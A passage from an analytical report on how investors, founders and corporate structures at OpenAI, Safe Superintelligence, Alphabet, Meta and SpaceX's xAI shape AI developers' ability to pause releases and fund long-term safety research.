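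The Japanese conglomerate SoftBank could reportedly also have reduced its investment if OpenAI had kept the old structure. Mint reports that SoftBank completed a $41bn investment two months after the restructuring.

A condition in a funding agreement is much better evidence of investor pressure than anything from the 2023 dispute over Altman's dismissal, but it doesn't prove that investors forced OpenAI to convert against its will. The planned conversion was public by 9 October 2024, so the investors may have been insisting on something OpenAI's managers already intended to do. Before the settlement, OpenAI argued that recapitalization would let it raise the capital its mission required. The condition might even have helped the managers, who could tell reluctant directors and state officials that keeping the old structure would cost too much.

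Competition also mattered, because Anthropic had no profit cap and investors who disliked OpenAI's could put their money there. The reported condition concerned how OpenAI would divide its profits and who might sit on its board. It did not require OpenAI to release a particular model or abandon a safety test. However, investors who obtain uncapped shares gain more from any later decision to move quickly.

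### Resistance to the first plan

OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have done more than remove the cap on profits. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would have had no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder.

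OpenAI needed to satisfy state officials because a charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis. She worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

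Former employees and other campaigners sent the two officials an open letter against the plan in April 2025. One campaigner, Page Hedley, had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. Nonprofits and labour leaders submitted a separate petition, which OpenAI (2025) answered in a letter to Bonta's office that May. Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI and had made an unsolicited takeover bid.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The attorneys general have an interest in claiming credit, but the claim is believable because they could have sued to stop the conversion. The funding conditions probably strengthened their position, since a long review could bring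 OpenAI closer to owing its investors money.

The influence of Musk and the campaigners is harder to judge. OpenAI changed its plan a year before the jury rejected Musk's claims, so it could not have known that his lawsuit would fail. His takeover bid may have had more effect than the lawsuit. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. OpenAI's managers therefore had their own reason to leave the nonprofit in control, as long as its directors were friendly to them.

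The May announcement also confirmed that OpenAI would remove its profit caps, giving investors shares with no limit on their profits. State officials secured continued nonprofit control.

### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake worth $130bn. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

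| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full control | Votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints all directors and must approve safety decisions |
| What directors weigh in safety decisions | The mission | At best, the mission balanced against profit | Only the mission |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
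| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About $30bn, according to press reports | 26%, worth $130bn, plus the warrant |

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the Foundation's new stake is worth more than its old one. The old stake's value depended mostly on profits above the caps, and OpenAI has not published the caps or the full terms of the Foundation's warrant.

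The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors, as well as the power to remove them. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Even if investors did remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

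The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI also requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. An ordinary PBC's directors could order or refuse the hypothetical $30bn pause, but OpenAI's would have to decide without considering the cost to shareholders.

Even so, directors could vote against the pause. A director might sincerely believe that humanity would be worse off if OpenAI let a more careless rival win. The Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology changes society. So the rule prevents directors from refusing for the sake of profit, but it lets them refuse because of competition, which is the reason they are most likely to give.

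The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's. It can require safeguards, and it can halt a model's release even when the thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but the memorandum doesn't explicitly mention a power to stop a training run. A September 2024 Foundation document, which OpenAI has not published, describes the committee's powers more fully.

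These terms best protect a decision to delay a release. An agreement with rivals to test each other's models would probably also count as a safety issue, although management would usually have to propose it. Funding for slow research is less certain, because directors could treat it as an ordinary budget decision and weigh it against profit. Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering other areas where profit and the mission conflict, such as lobbying.

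OpenAI also gave up an older safeguard. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover them. The nonprofit could therefore have kept an AGI system off the market. The Foundation now has no special right to govern AGI beyond its power over directors and safety decisions. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

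### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

Jennings said the settlement keeps the safety mission first throughout OpenAI. Not For Private Gain still argues that the restructuring is contrary to the charity's mission, but calls it a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It also says state oversight may be closer in practice than it was before 2025. Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission. The officials can also go to court over a specific broken promise, which is easier to prove than a general failure to serve humanity.

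Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The directors' attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 is arguably such evidence, but it also supports Weissman's view that the control was illusory, since the attempt failed even though the directors had full legal authority.

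The overlap between the two boards makes his criticism more persuasive. When the settlement took effect, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation's directors were appointing themselves and were responsible for supervising themselves. The settlement requires that, within a year, a second director serve only the Foundation, and that directors receive annual training on the duties of each role, but most of the Foundation's directors would still sit on both boards. Directors who approve the company's sales plans may find it hard to decide that a product is too dangerous to sell.

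The overlap matters less for safety decisions, because the mission-only rule applies to a director in either role. It matters more when directors decide whether something is a safety issue at all, or whether to replace a colleague who gives too much weight to growth. The committee consists of part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, so it needs its own staff and experts to do more than approve what managers bring it.

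The Foundation also has money at stake. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, since it receives the extra shares only if the share price rises tenfold by a deadline. Its right to profits above the old cap created a similar incentive, but without a deadline.

If the nonprofit's control is only nominal, OpenAI's managers may benefit more than its investors. Not For Private Gain suggests that directors loyal mainly to the company could use the Foundation's voting power to protect themselves from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Altman and his colleagues would then have more freedom from investors than an ordinary company's managers do. They could use that freedom to delay a dangerous model, or to release one that nervous investors wanted to hold back.

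Fried, the law professor who studied Ben & Jerry's with Reiter, thinks OpenAI's directors are not really any more constrained than they were in 2023, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). He says that Altman selected the current board and that it probably won't do anything crazy soon, but later boards may be less friendly. Weissman thinks the nonprofit is too weak to resist the business, while Fried thinks it might one day damage the business, and both could be right at different times with different directors.

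Fried is less concerned that OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form for 2024, a change that drew criticism when a scholar of nonprofits noticed it. The settlement defines the mission using the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the change to the form should have little effect on what directors must consider.

If the committee had halted a release over management's objections, that would be good evidence that it has real control, but there is no public record of it doing so. OpenAI said that its pause in September 2026 did real harm to its competitive position, but it didn't say in its November statement whether the committee had any part in the decision.

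### OpenAI's plans to list its shares

Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the settlement. OpenAI can't change its agreement with California unilaterally, because ending it requires the written consent of both sides. But the Foundation's board can give up the Foundation's Class N shares, and the promise of nonprofit control lasts only while the Foundation holds them. California would presumably receive notice, since giving up the shares would change who controls the company, and its attorney general could sue if the directors had betrayed the mission. If OpenAI asked to weaken the settlement soon after a disappointing attempt to go public, that would be strong evidence that investors were behind the request.

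OpenAI had filed confidential paperwork for a listing by 8 June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, citing Reuters, reports that the company later postponed its plans. In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready for an IPO in 2027.

The settlement does not seem to have deterred private investors so far. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* describes talks to raise about $30bn, with SoftBank among the possible investors, at a valuation above $1,400bn. That is nearly three times OpenAI's valuation at the time of the settlement, although the whole market for AI companies also rose. These investors may think the Foundation will rarely use its powers, or they may expect profits large enough to make up for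 an occasional delay. If the 2027 listing slipped, the new money would also leave OpenAI with less need to accept whatever terms public investors demanded.

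## Money and compute for long-term safety research: Superalignment and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI's 2025 settlement may not protect funding for long-term safety research, which the company had earlier tried to protect with a public promise. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of its compute to studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people, but it disbanded the team responsible ten months later. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led the team, then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company with no products, where safety researchers would not have to compete with product teams for chips.

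### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI called the team Superalignment. Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. In 2023 developers relied heavily on people to judge a model's answers, which stops working once the answers are too advanced for people to judge. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and run it on vast amounts of compute. A shortage of chips would therefore hurt this team more than it would a group writing theoretical papers.

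In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This covered only compute secured by July 2023, so the promise was much smaller than the fifth of the company's total computing power that many readers probably took it to mean. OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to the Superalignment team, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted compute used elsewhere in the company.

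Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units over the next year and then doubled its use every year. It would use 1,500 units over four years, and the pledge would come to 20 units, or 1.3% of that total.

OpenAI also set no timetable for delivering the compute. A source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Nobody outside the company had a contract that would let them enforce the promise. The nonprofit's directors could presumably have ordered managers to deliver the compute, but Kahn does not describe them trying.

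### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

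daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of an investigation by the *New Yorker*, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute. This is a secondhand figure, and the summary does not explain who calculated it or what total it refers to. Both things matter a lot. As the invented numbers show, 1–2% of everything OpenAI used could be close to the full pledge if the company was growing fast enough. OpenAI might even have argued that most of the compute was due in the fourth year, except that it disbanded the team in the first.

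A developer can reasonably count testing its new chatbot for dangerous answers as safety work, so the share of resources it reports spending on safety may rise while long-term research gets nothing. Outsiders can't check the figure without the developer's own records of which team used which chips.

Kahn's sources all spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back a former employee's vested shares if that person criticized the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. Even if it is never enforced, such a clause gives staff a financial reason not to tell anyone that their employer has broken a safety promise.

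### How the team ended

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and he attributed it to plans for a new company. Jan Leike, the team's other leader, announced his resignation on 17 May. In a series of posts giving his reasons, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its wider research.

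Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. They emphasized rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical methods for controlling future ones. This is scientifically respectable, since researchers can learn things from an existing system that they can't learn from a hypothetical one. Such testing is also the kind of safety work that is easiest to defend to investors. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the missing compute.

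OpenAI's own executives refused the team's requests for compute, and nothing in Kahn's account suggests that investors told them to. The executives had other uses for the chips, such as serving customers or training the next model before a competitor did. Office politics may have contributed. Five sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and the team lost the one leader with enough standing to argue for its budget. But another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, so the failed dismissal can't be the whole explanation. Investors probably mattered indirectly, because OpenAI would soon need more of their money and successful products were the best way to get it.

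### A company with nothing to sell

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, SSI said it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and a business model that left its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It called this a "straight-shot" approach, meaning it would not release weaker products along the way. SSI planned to advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them.

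The statement did not mention any legal mechanism for limiting investors' influence. Hetzner (2024) noted that SSI had not said whether it would cap profits, as OpenAI then did, or how it would earn its investors a return. Without such a mechanism, the insulation depends on the founders keeping control and the company having enough cash.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has not been short of money so far. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that it raised $1bn within four months of its launch. In 2025 it raised another $2bn at a valuation of $32bn, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its backers include the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025), citing one source, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet,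 and the chipmaker Nvidia have also invested.

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia announced a further investment in SSI. The companies did not disclose the amount, but a person briefed on the deal told Reuters journalist Seetharaman that it was $5bn. This would bring the total to $8bn, the figure Singh cites from *The Economist*, although Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7bn. Neither company announced a new valuation, and Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) still used the $32bn valuation from 2025.

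### Why investors pay for research without revenue

Suppose an investor buys shares in SSI at its $32bn valuation, believing it has a 5% chance of becoming worth $2,000bn and a 95% chance of becoming worthless. These numbers are invented too, apart from the valuation. On those odds, the company is worth $100bn on average, about three times the valuation. The investment would break even on average with a 1.6% chance of success. Later funding rounds would shrink the investor's share of the company, and halving it would raise the break-even chance to 3.2%. The investor will most likely lose everything, but a fund with stakes in many companies can absorb that loss.

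An investor can also profit long before anyone builds a superintelligence, by selling the shares to somebody more optimistic. According to the website i-SCOOP, Meta tried and failed to buy all of SSI before Gross left to join Meta in July 2025, and Sutskever then became chief executive. Patient investors can fund years of research, but they can't stop a richer company from hiring the people who do it.

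Nvidia has other reasons to invest. Globes expects SSI to repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors, which would let Nvidia recover some of its money even if SSI never earned anything. The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's current and future computing systems.

None of these reasons requires an investor to care about safety. Singh reports figures from *The Economist* on 29 new research laboratories that raised $23bn in total, fewer than 35% of which had released a commercial product. The laboratories have a variety of aims, so investors seem willing to wait for AI research in general. They might lose patience with SSI if its researchers concluded that nobody could build a superintelligence safely. That finding would be very useful for safety, but it would make SSI's shares nearly worthless.

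### Whether SSI will still release nothing

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," he answered. He liked being able to ignore the daily competition between companies, but said the plan might change because the work could take much longer than expected and because people might need to see powerful AI in use, not just read about it, to understand it. He had come to think it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, and said this might affect SSI's plans. He added that even if SSI had gone straight to superintelligence, it would have released it gradually.

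Patel also objected that engineers made aeroplanes and the Linux operating system safer mostly by putting them into use and fixing what went wrong. If AI is similar, a company that releases nothing avoids commercial pressure but also misses many of the failures it needs to learn from.

They also disagreed about whether SSI had enough money. Sutskever said that the $3bn it had raised by then went further than it seemed, because its rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and need researchers for product features. He also said SSI could prove its ideas without the largest computers. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5bn to $6bn a year on experiments alone. A safety team that actually received a fifth of that would have at least $1bn a year, which SSI's $3bn could have matched for three years at most. SSI also has to pay for making its system more capable,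 so not all of its money is safety spending.

By July 2026 SSI had decided that its research was worth scaling up, and it expected Nvidia's investment to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. This is consistent with what Sutskever told Patel, since he had also said that more compute helps a company build the best possible system. But SSI now relies on a supplier for the next stage of its work. In NVIDIA (2026), the announcement of the deal, SSI still described itself as a straight-shot company with one product.

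A month later, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides owns shares in SSI, said the company planned to launch its first model in August. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release. He didn't name the developer, but 机器之心 thought it was probably SSI. Both men would benefit from more excitement about SSI. No release seems to have followed, and in late October Singh was still describing the company by the goal on its website.

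Globes reported in August that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, but it did not name anyone who had seen this happen. The claim is plausible, because investors who hope to sell their shares need something to show the next buyer. But nine months before that report, Sutskever had already explained why he might release something sooner, citing safety and public understanding. If SSI launches a model soon, the timing alone won't show that investors forced it to.

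### What SSI has shared

SSI published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心, and for a long time its website had little more than a mission statement and a job application link. When Patel's questions touched on a machine learning principle Sutskever had opinions about, Sutskever said circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail.

The Superalignment team did better than this with a fraction of the compute OpenAI had promised it. When OpenAI announced the team, it said it would share the results widely and that making other companies' models safe was an important part of the work. The team published its December 2023 experiments within six months of that announcement.

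SSI may have good reasons for secrecy, since it works on safety and capabilities together and a paper about one could help a reckless competitor with the other. But it also has a strong financial reason, because its research is all it has to sell. Publishing a safety method would give away part of what its investors paid for, while a company with a popular product could publish one and keep its customers. SSI made an exception for Nvidia, which received what the announcement called "rare access" to SSI's research before investing.

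Sutskever told Patel that he expected fierce competitors to work together more on safety as AI became more powerful, and that it would help if some kind of agreement could restrain the most powerful systems. Such an agreement might cost his investors money. If it capped SSI's value at $500bn, the 5% chance in the earlier example would be worth $25bn, less than the $32bn valuation at which they bought their shares in 2025.

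## AI laboratories inside founder-controlled companies: Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Sutskever can ignore short-term pressure only while SSI's founders control the company and have money left. Founders have more durable control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, each of which owns a frontier developer (Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI). All three companies have sold shares to the public, but their founders still hold more than half of the votes. Outside investors can complain or sell their shares, but they can't replace the board.

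Evidence from founder-controlled companies so far gives little support to the claim that investors stop developers from being careful. If investors were the main obstacle, founders who can ignore them should be the most willing to pause, pay for slow research and cooperate with rivals. This is a rough test, because three companies are a tiny sample and their founders differ in much more than their voting rights.

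### How founders outvote their investors

Founders usually keep control through dual-class shares. Suppose a founder owns ten of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 90, with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, with only 10% of the money at stake. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 60% at Meta.

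The hypothetical developer from the first section shows why founder control matters for safety. Pausing would cost its shareholders $30bn and save them $5bn in expected losses, leaving them $25bn worse off. A founder with 10% of the shares would bear $2.5bn of that loss. If he values other people's safety, or his own reputation, at more than $2.5bn, he can order the pause and nobody can vote him out. The other shareholders might fairly resent losing $22.5bn, but society would avoid an expected loss of $100bn.

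A reckless founder likewise bears only a small share of the losses he causes. If he badly wants to be first to build a superintelligence and rushes out a model, losing shareholders $25bn, his own share of the loss is only $2.5bn. Investors who fear lawsuits or angry customers would normally try to stop him, but in a founder-controlled company they can't.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control over AI as an identifiable person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the decision. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act. At a founder-controlled company, it is easy to identify who makes the decisions but much harder to name anyone who could stop that person.

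### DeepMind's attempts to become independent of Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory co-founded by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale, and later negotiated for years to make the laboratory more independent. They proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, according to a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). They reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

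Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. Google had reportedly told DeepMind that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense after Google had invested so much in the laboratory. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but most of the board's members would be Google executives, whose employer stood to profit from that work.

Alphabet's refusal to spin out DeepMind was direct investor pressure, because Alphabet owned all of DeepMind and funded it. Public shareholders are a less likely cause, since Page and Brin could have outvoted any who disliked a spin-out, and there is no sign that any asked them to refuse one. Competition is also a weak explanation, because the spin-out talks ended 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the rush to build chatbots. The simplest explanation is that Alphabet had paid for DeepMind and wanted to keep it. DeepMind had no protection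 from Alphabet comparable to the founders' votes, which shielded Alphabet from its own shareholders.

Independence might not have changed much. A nonprofit DeepMind would still have needed someone to pay for its chips, and OpenAI's history suggests that funder would have gained a lot of influence. But DeepMind could have had directors outside Google with the power to refuse a release.

In 2023 Google instead merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, under Hassabis. He can call for slower development, and Rosenbacke and colleagues record that in September 2026 he said a proposal for it was heading in the right direction. But he runs one part of Alphabet, and he would need the agreement of the people who control the rest to commit the company to anything expensive.

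### Meta's delay and its refusal to slow down with others

Zuckerberg has used his freedom to delay at least one product. In a post on 15 September 2026, he wrote that Meta had held back Muse, its personal AI assistant, for several months to work on safety and security, and that it had not called for everyone else to do this first. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), a Telugu news report, reproduces the post in English.

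He was writing during a debate about whether the whole industry should slow down, and he thought each developer already had good enough reasons to be careful. In his view, people won't want an AI agent that doesn't do what they ask, so a developer that neglects alignment will fall behind. A developer whose model causes harm may also have to pay for the damage. Each company can also hire independent evaluators, as Meta says it already does in several areas, without waiting for the others.

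Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed the significant majority of its compute to serving people. He contrasted this with racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that market pressure would hold companies to account, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

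This argument that safety is profitable works well for an assistant that might delete its owner's email, but poorly for something like the hypothetical $20,000bn accident.

The delay counts in favour of founder control, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on Zuckerberg's own account, and he didn't say what Meta's tests had found or when it had originally planned to release Muse. Software companies often ship products late for more ordinary reasons. The delay also seems to have done Meta little harm. Muse went to the top of Apple's App Store when it came out in September, according to *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026). And Meta delayed a release, whereas the people calling for a slowdown wanted AI capabilities to improve more slowly.

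Meta's competitive position explains Zuckerberg's opposition to a joint slowdown better than pressure from investors, who couldn't have removed him for agreeing to one. In September Meta's models were behind those of its main rivals, and an agreement to slow down might have kept them there. This explanation became weaker a month later, when Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. In an interview, Zuckerberg said the two models had reached the frontier and again rejected a coordinated slowdown. He may simply believe that a slowdown is unnecessary, though that belief also suits Meta, which has just started to catch up and plans to sell Muse subscriptions at $20 or $100 a month.

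Zuckerberg's refusal matters to the other developers because, as Forlini argues, a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link. If Meta keeps going, the others must speed up again or risk losing their lead. Meta's outside shareholders couldn't overrule Zuckerberg even if they wanted a joint pause, as the owners of the invented developer should. But if he changed his mind, he could commit Meta to one without worrying that shareholders would replace him, whereas the chief executive of an ordinary listed company would have to consider how investors might vote.

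### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which is similar to a Delaware public benefit corporation but has a stricter reporting rule. Nevada required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year and to publish a report on its public impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

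xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing it. The change came to light later, when CNBC reported on Nevada's corporate records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time, so he was accusing one AI company of betraying its public purpose while removing the legal commitment to a public purpose from his own.

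Investors could have asked for the change, since xAI had disclosed plans to raise at least $1bn a few months earlier. When OpenAI's investors wanted a different structure, they reportedly put a condition in the funding agreement, but no such condition has become public at xAI. Musk controlled the company and could have wanted to avoid the annual assessment himself, which would explain the change at least as well.

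xAI took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then acquired xAI in February 2026 and prepared to list its own shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Its website told prospective buyers to expect trading to begin on 12 June, according to a copy of the site that SpaceX included in its offering documents.

Those buyers would get little control, according to SpaceX's draft prospectus of 3 June, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk would have about 82% of the votes after the listing, compared with the 85.1% that Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported beforehand. His Class B shares carry ten votes each. Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists, and only they can remove Musk from the board or as chief executive. SpaceX is therefore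 a controlled company, meaning that one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq doesn't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors, and SpaceX planned to use some of the exemptions available.

SpaceX's shareholders will also struggle to put proposals to a vote. To propose anything other than a director nominee, a shareholder must have held at least 3% of the company's voting shares for six months. A 3% stake was worth about $53bn at the expected offering price of $135 a share. The shareholder must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold about 18%, so none of them could meet this requirement without asking for his support.

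SpaceX's bylaws set the same 3% threshold for suing directors on the company's behalf. At a listed Delaware PBC, shareholders who think the board has neglected the public benefit need at most $2m worth of shares to sue. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a shareholder who reached 3% would still have to prove something as serious as fraud or intentional misconduct. The company acknowledged that the courts have not fully tested these Texas rules.

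The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include American pension funds and foundations with about $5.2tn in combined assets, objected on 9 June to SpaceX's plan to give some shares more votes than others. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), it asked SpaceX to give every share one vote, or at least to end the extra votes within seven years unless each class of shareholders agreed to extend them. The council accepted that founder-led companies can create a lot of value, but argued that unequal votes tend to entrench managers and reduce shareholder value in the longer term. SpaceX later confirmed in a notice that it had sold the shares anyway.

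Giving outside investors more votes would not necessarily make xAI more careful. The council's members have a duty to protect retirement savings, and they could use their votes to demand faster growth as easily as more safety testing. But they would have the power to object if Musk took a risk that threatened the company's value.

Musk has more of his own money at stake than the founder in the earlier example. The share counts in SpaceX's draft prospectus imply that he owns a little under half of the company, so he would bear almost half of any loss to shareholders, whether it came from a reckless decision or from a costly precaution such as a pause. He publicly supported slower development in September 2026, and he could begin it at xAI without any other shareholder's agreement.

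### What outside shareholders have asked for

Shareholders of listed companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most of these votes are advisory, so the board may ignore even a majority. The results, adjusted for the founders' votes, are still one of the few public records of what investors want from these companies.

Suppose a founder holds 51% of the votes and opposes a proposal that wins 20%. If everyone votes, all of the support comes from the other shareholders, who hold 49%, so about 41% of their votes are in favour. Even if they all supported the proposal, it would lose by 49% to 51%. If the founder held 60%, the same 20% result would mean that half of the other shareholders' votes were in favour.

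Alphabet's board recommended voting against all ten shareholder proposals at the company's meeting on 5 June 2026 (Alphabet, 2026), and all of them failed. One asked for every share to carry one vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis on the website of a company that sells data from regulatory filings, reports that this proposal won 31% of the vote overall. It estimates that support was 96% without the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. If Class B holders all voted no, these figures imply that they cast about two-thirds of the votes. The same analysis finds that most of the unaffiliated voting power opposed Alphabet's executive pay programme, which passed.

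The previous year, Alphabet's shareholders rejected all 13 investor proposals and re-elected every director, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*. Page won with 10.12bn votes to 2.38bn, but if Class B holders again cast about two-thirds of the votes and all supported him, more than half of the remaining votes went against him. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, faced only 149 million votes against, so shareholders seem to have objected to Page in particular. They might have been protesting about voting rights, his work as a director or something else.

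Three of the 2026 proposals at Alphabet were about AI. According to Boardroom Alpha's meeting guide, *Alphabet Inc*, they covered board oversight of AI, AI-generated misinformation, and oversight of the data that AI uses. The rest covered topics such as water use, climate, privacy and content moderation. These topics suggest that nobody proposed pausing training or agreeing on limits with competitors.

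Some investors have instead asked Alphabet for a report. A proposal probably from the 2025 meeting requested annual reporting on the risks that unethical or improper use of data in AI posed to Alphabet's operations and finances and to public welfare. It won 12.37% of the vote, according to *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in a database run by PRI, a network of investors. If Class B holders cast two-thirds of the votes and all opposed the proposal, about 37% of the other shareholders' votes supported it. That is a respectable minority, but a report would cost Alphabet very little compared with a pause.

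The proposal on board oversight, apparently the one listed in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, comes closest to addressing who could stop a dangerous model. But Alphabet's directors would do the overseeing, and the founders' votes decide who those directors are.

The lack of proposals for a pause doesn't prove that shareholders would oppose one. American companies can usually exclude proposals that interfere with their ordinary business, and a demand to stop a particular training run would be an obvious candidate. Investors who care about the risk therefore have a reason to ask for a report instead, which is more likely to reach a vote.

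Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling founder, so a shareholder proposal there could in principle pass without one person's consent, but it must first reach the ballot. In 2025 Amazon asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to let it exclude 12 proposals. The SEC's staff agreed to five of the requests, the sponsors withdrew three proposals, and four went to a vote. In 2026 the SEC was no longer reviewing such requests in the same way, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon tried to exclude reached a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Managers can therefore avoid much shareholder pressure even when no founder controls the company.

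### Whether the stock market rewards speed

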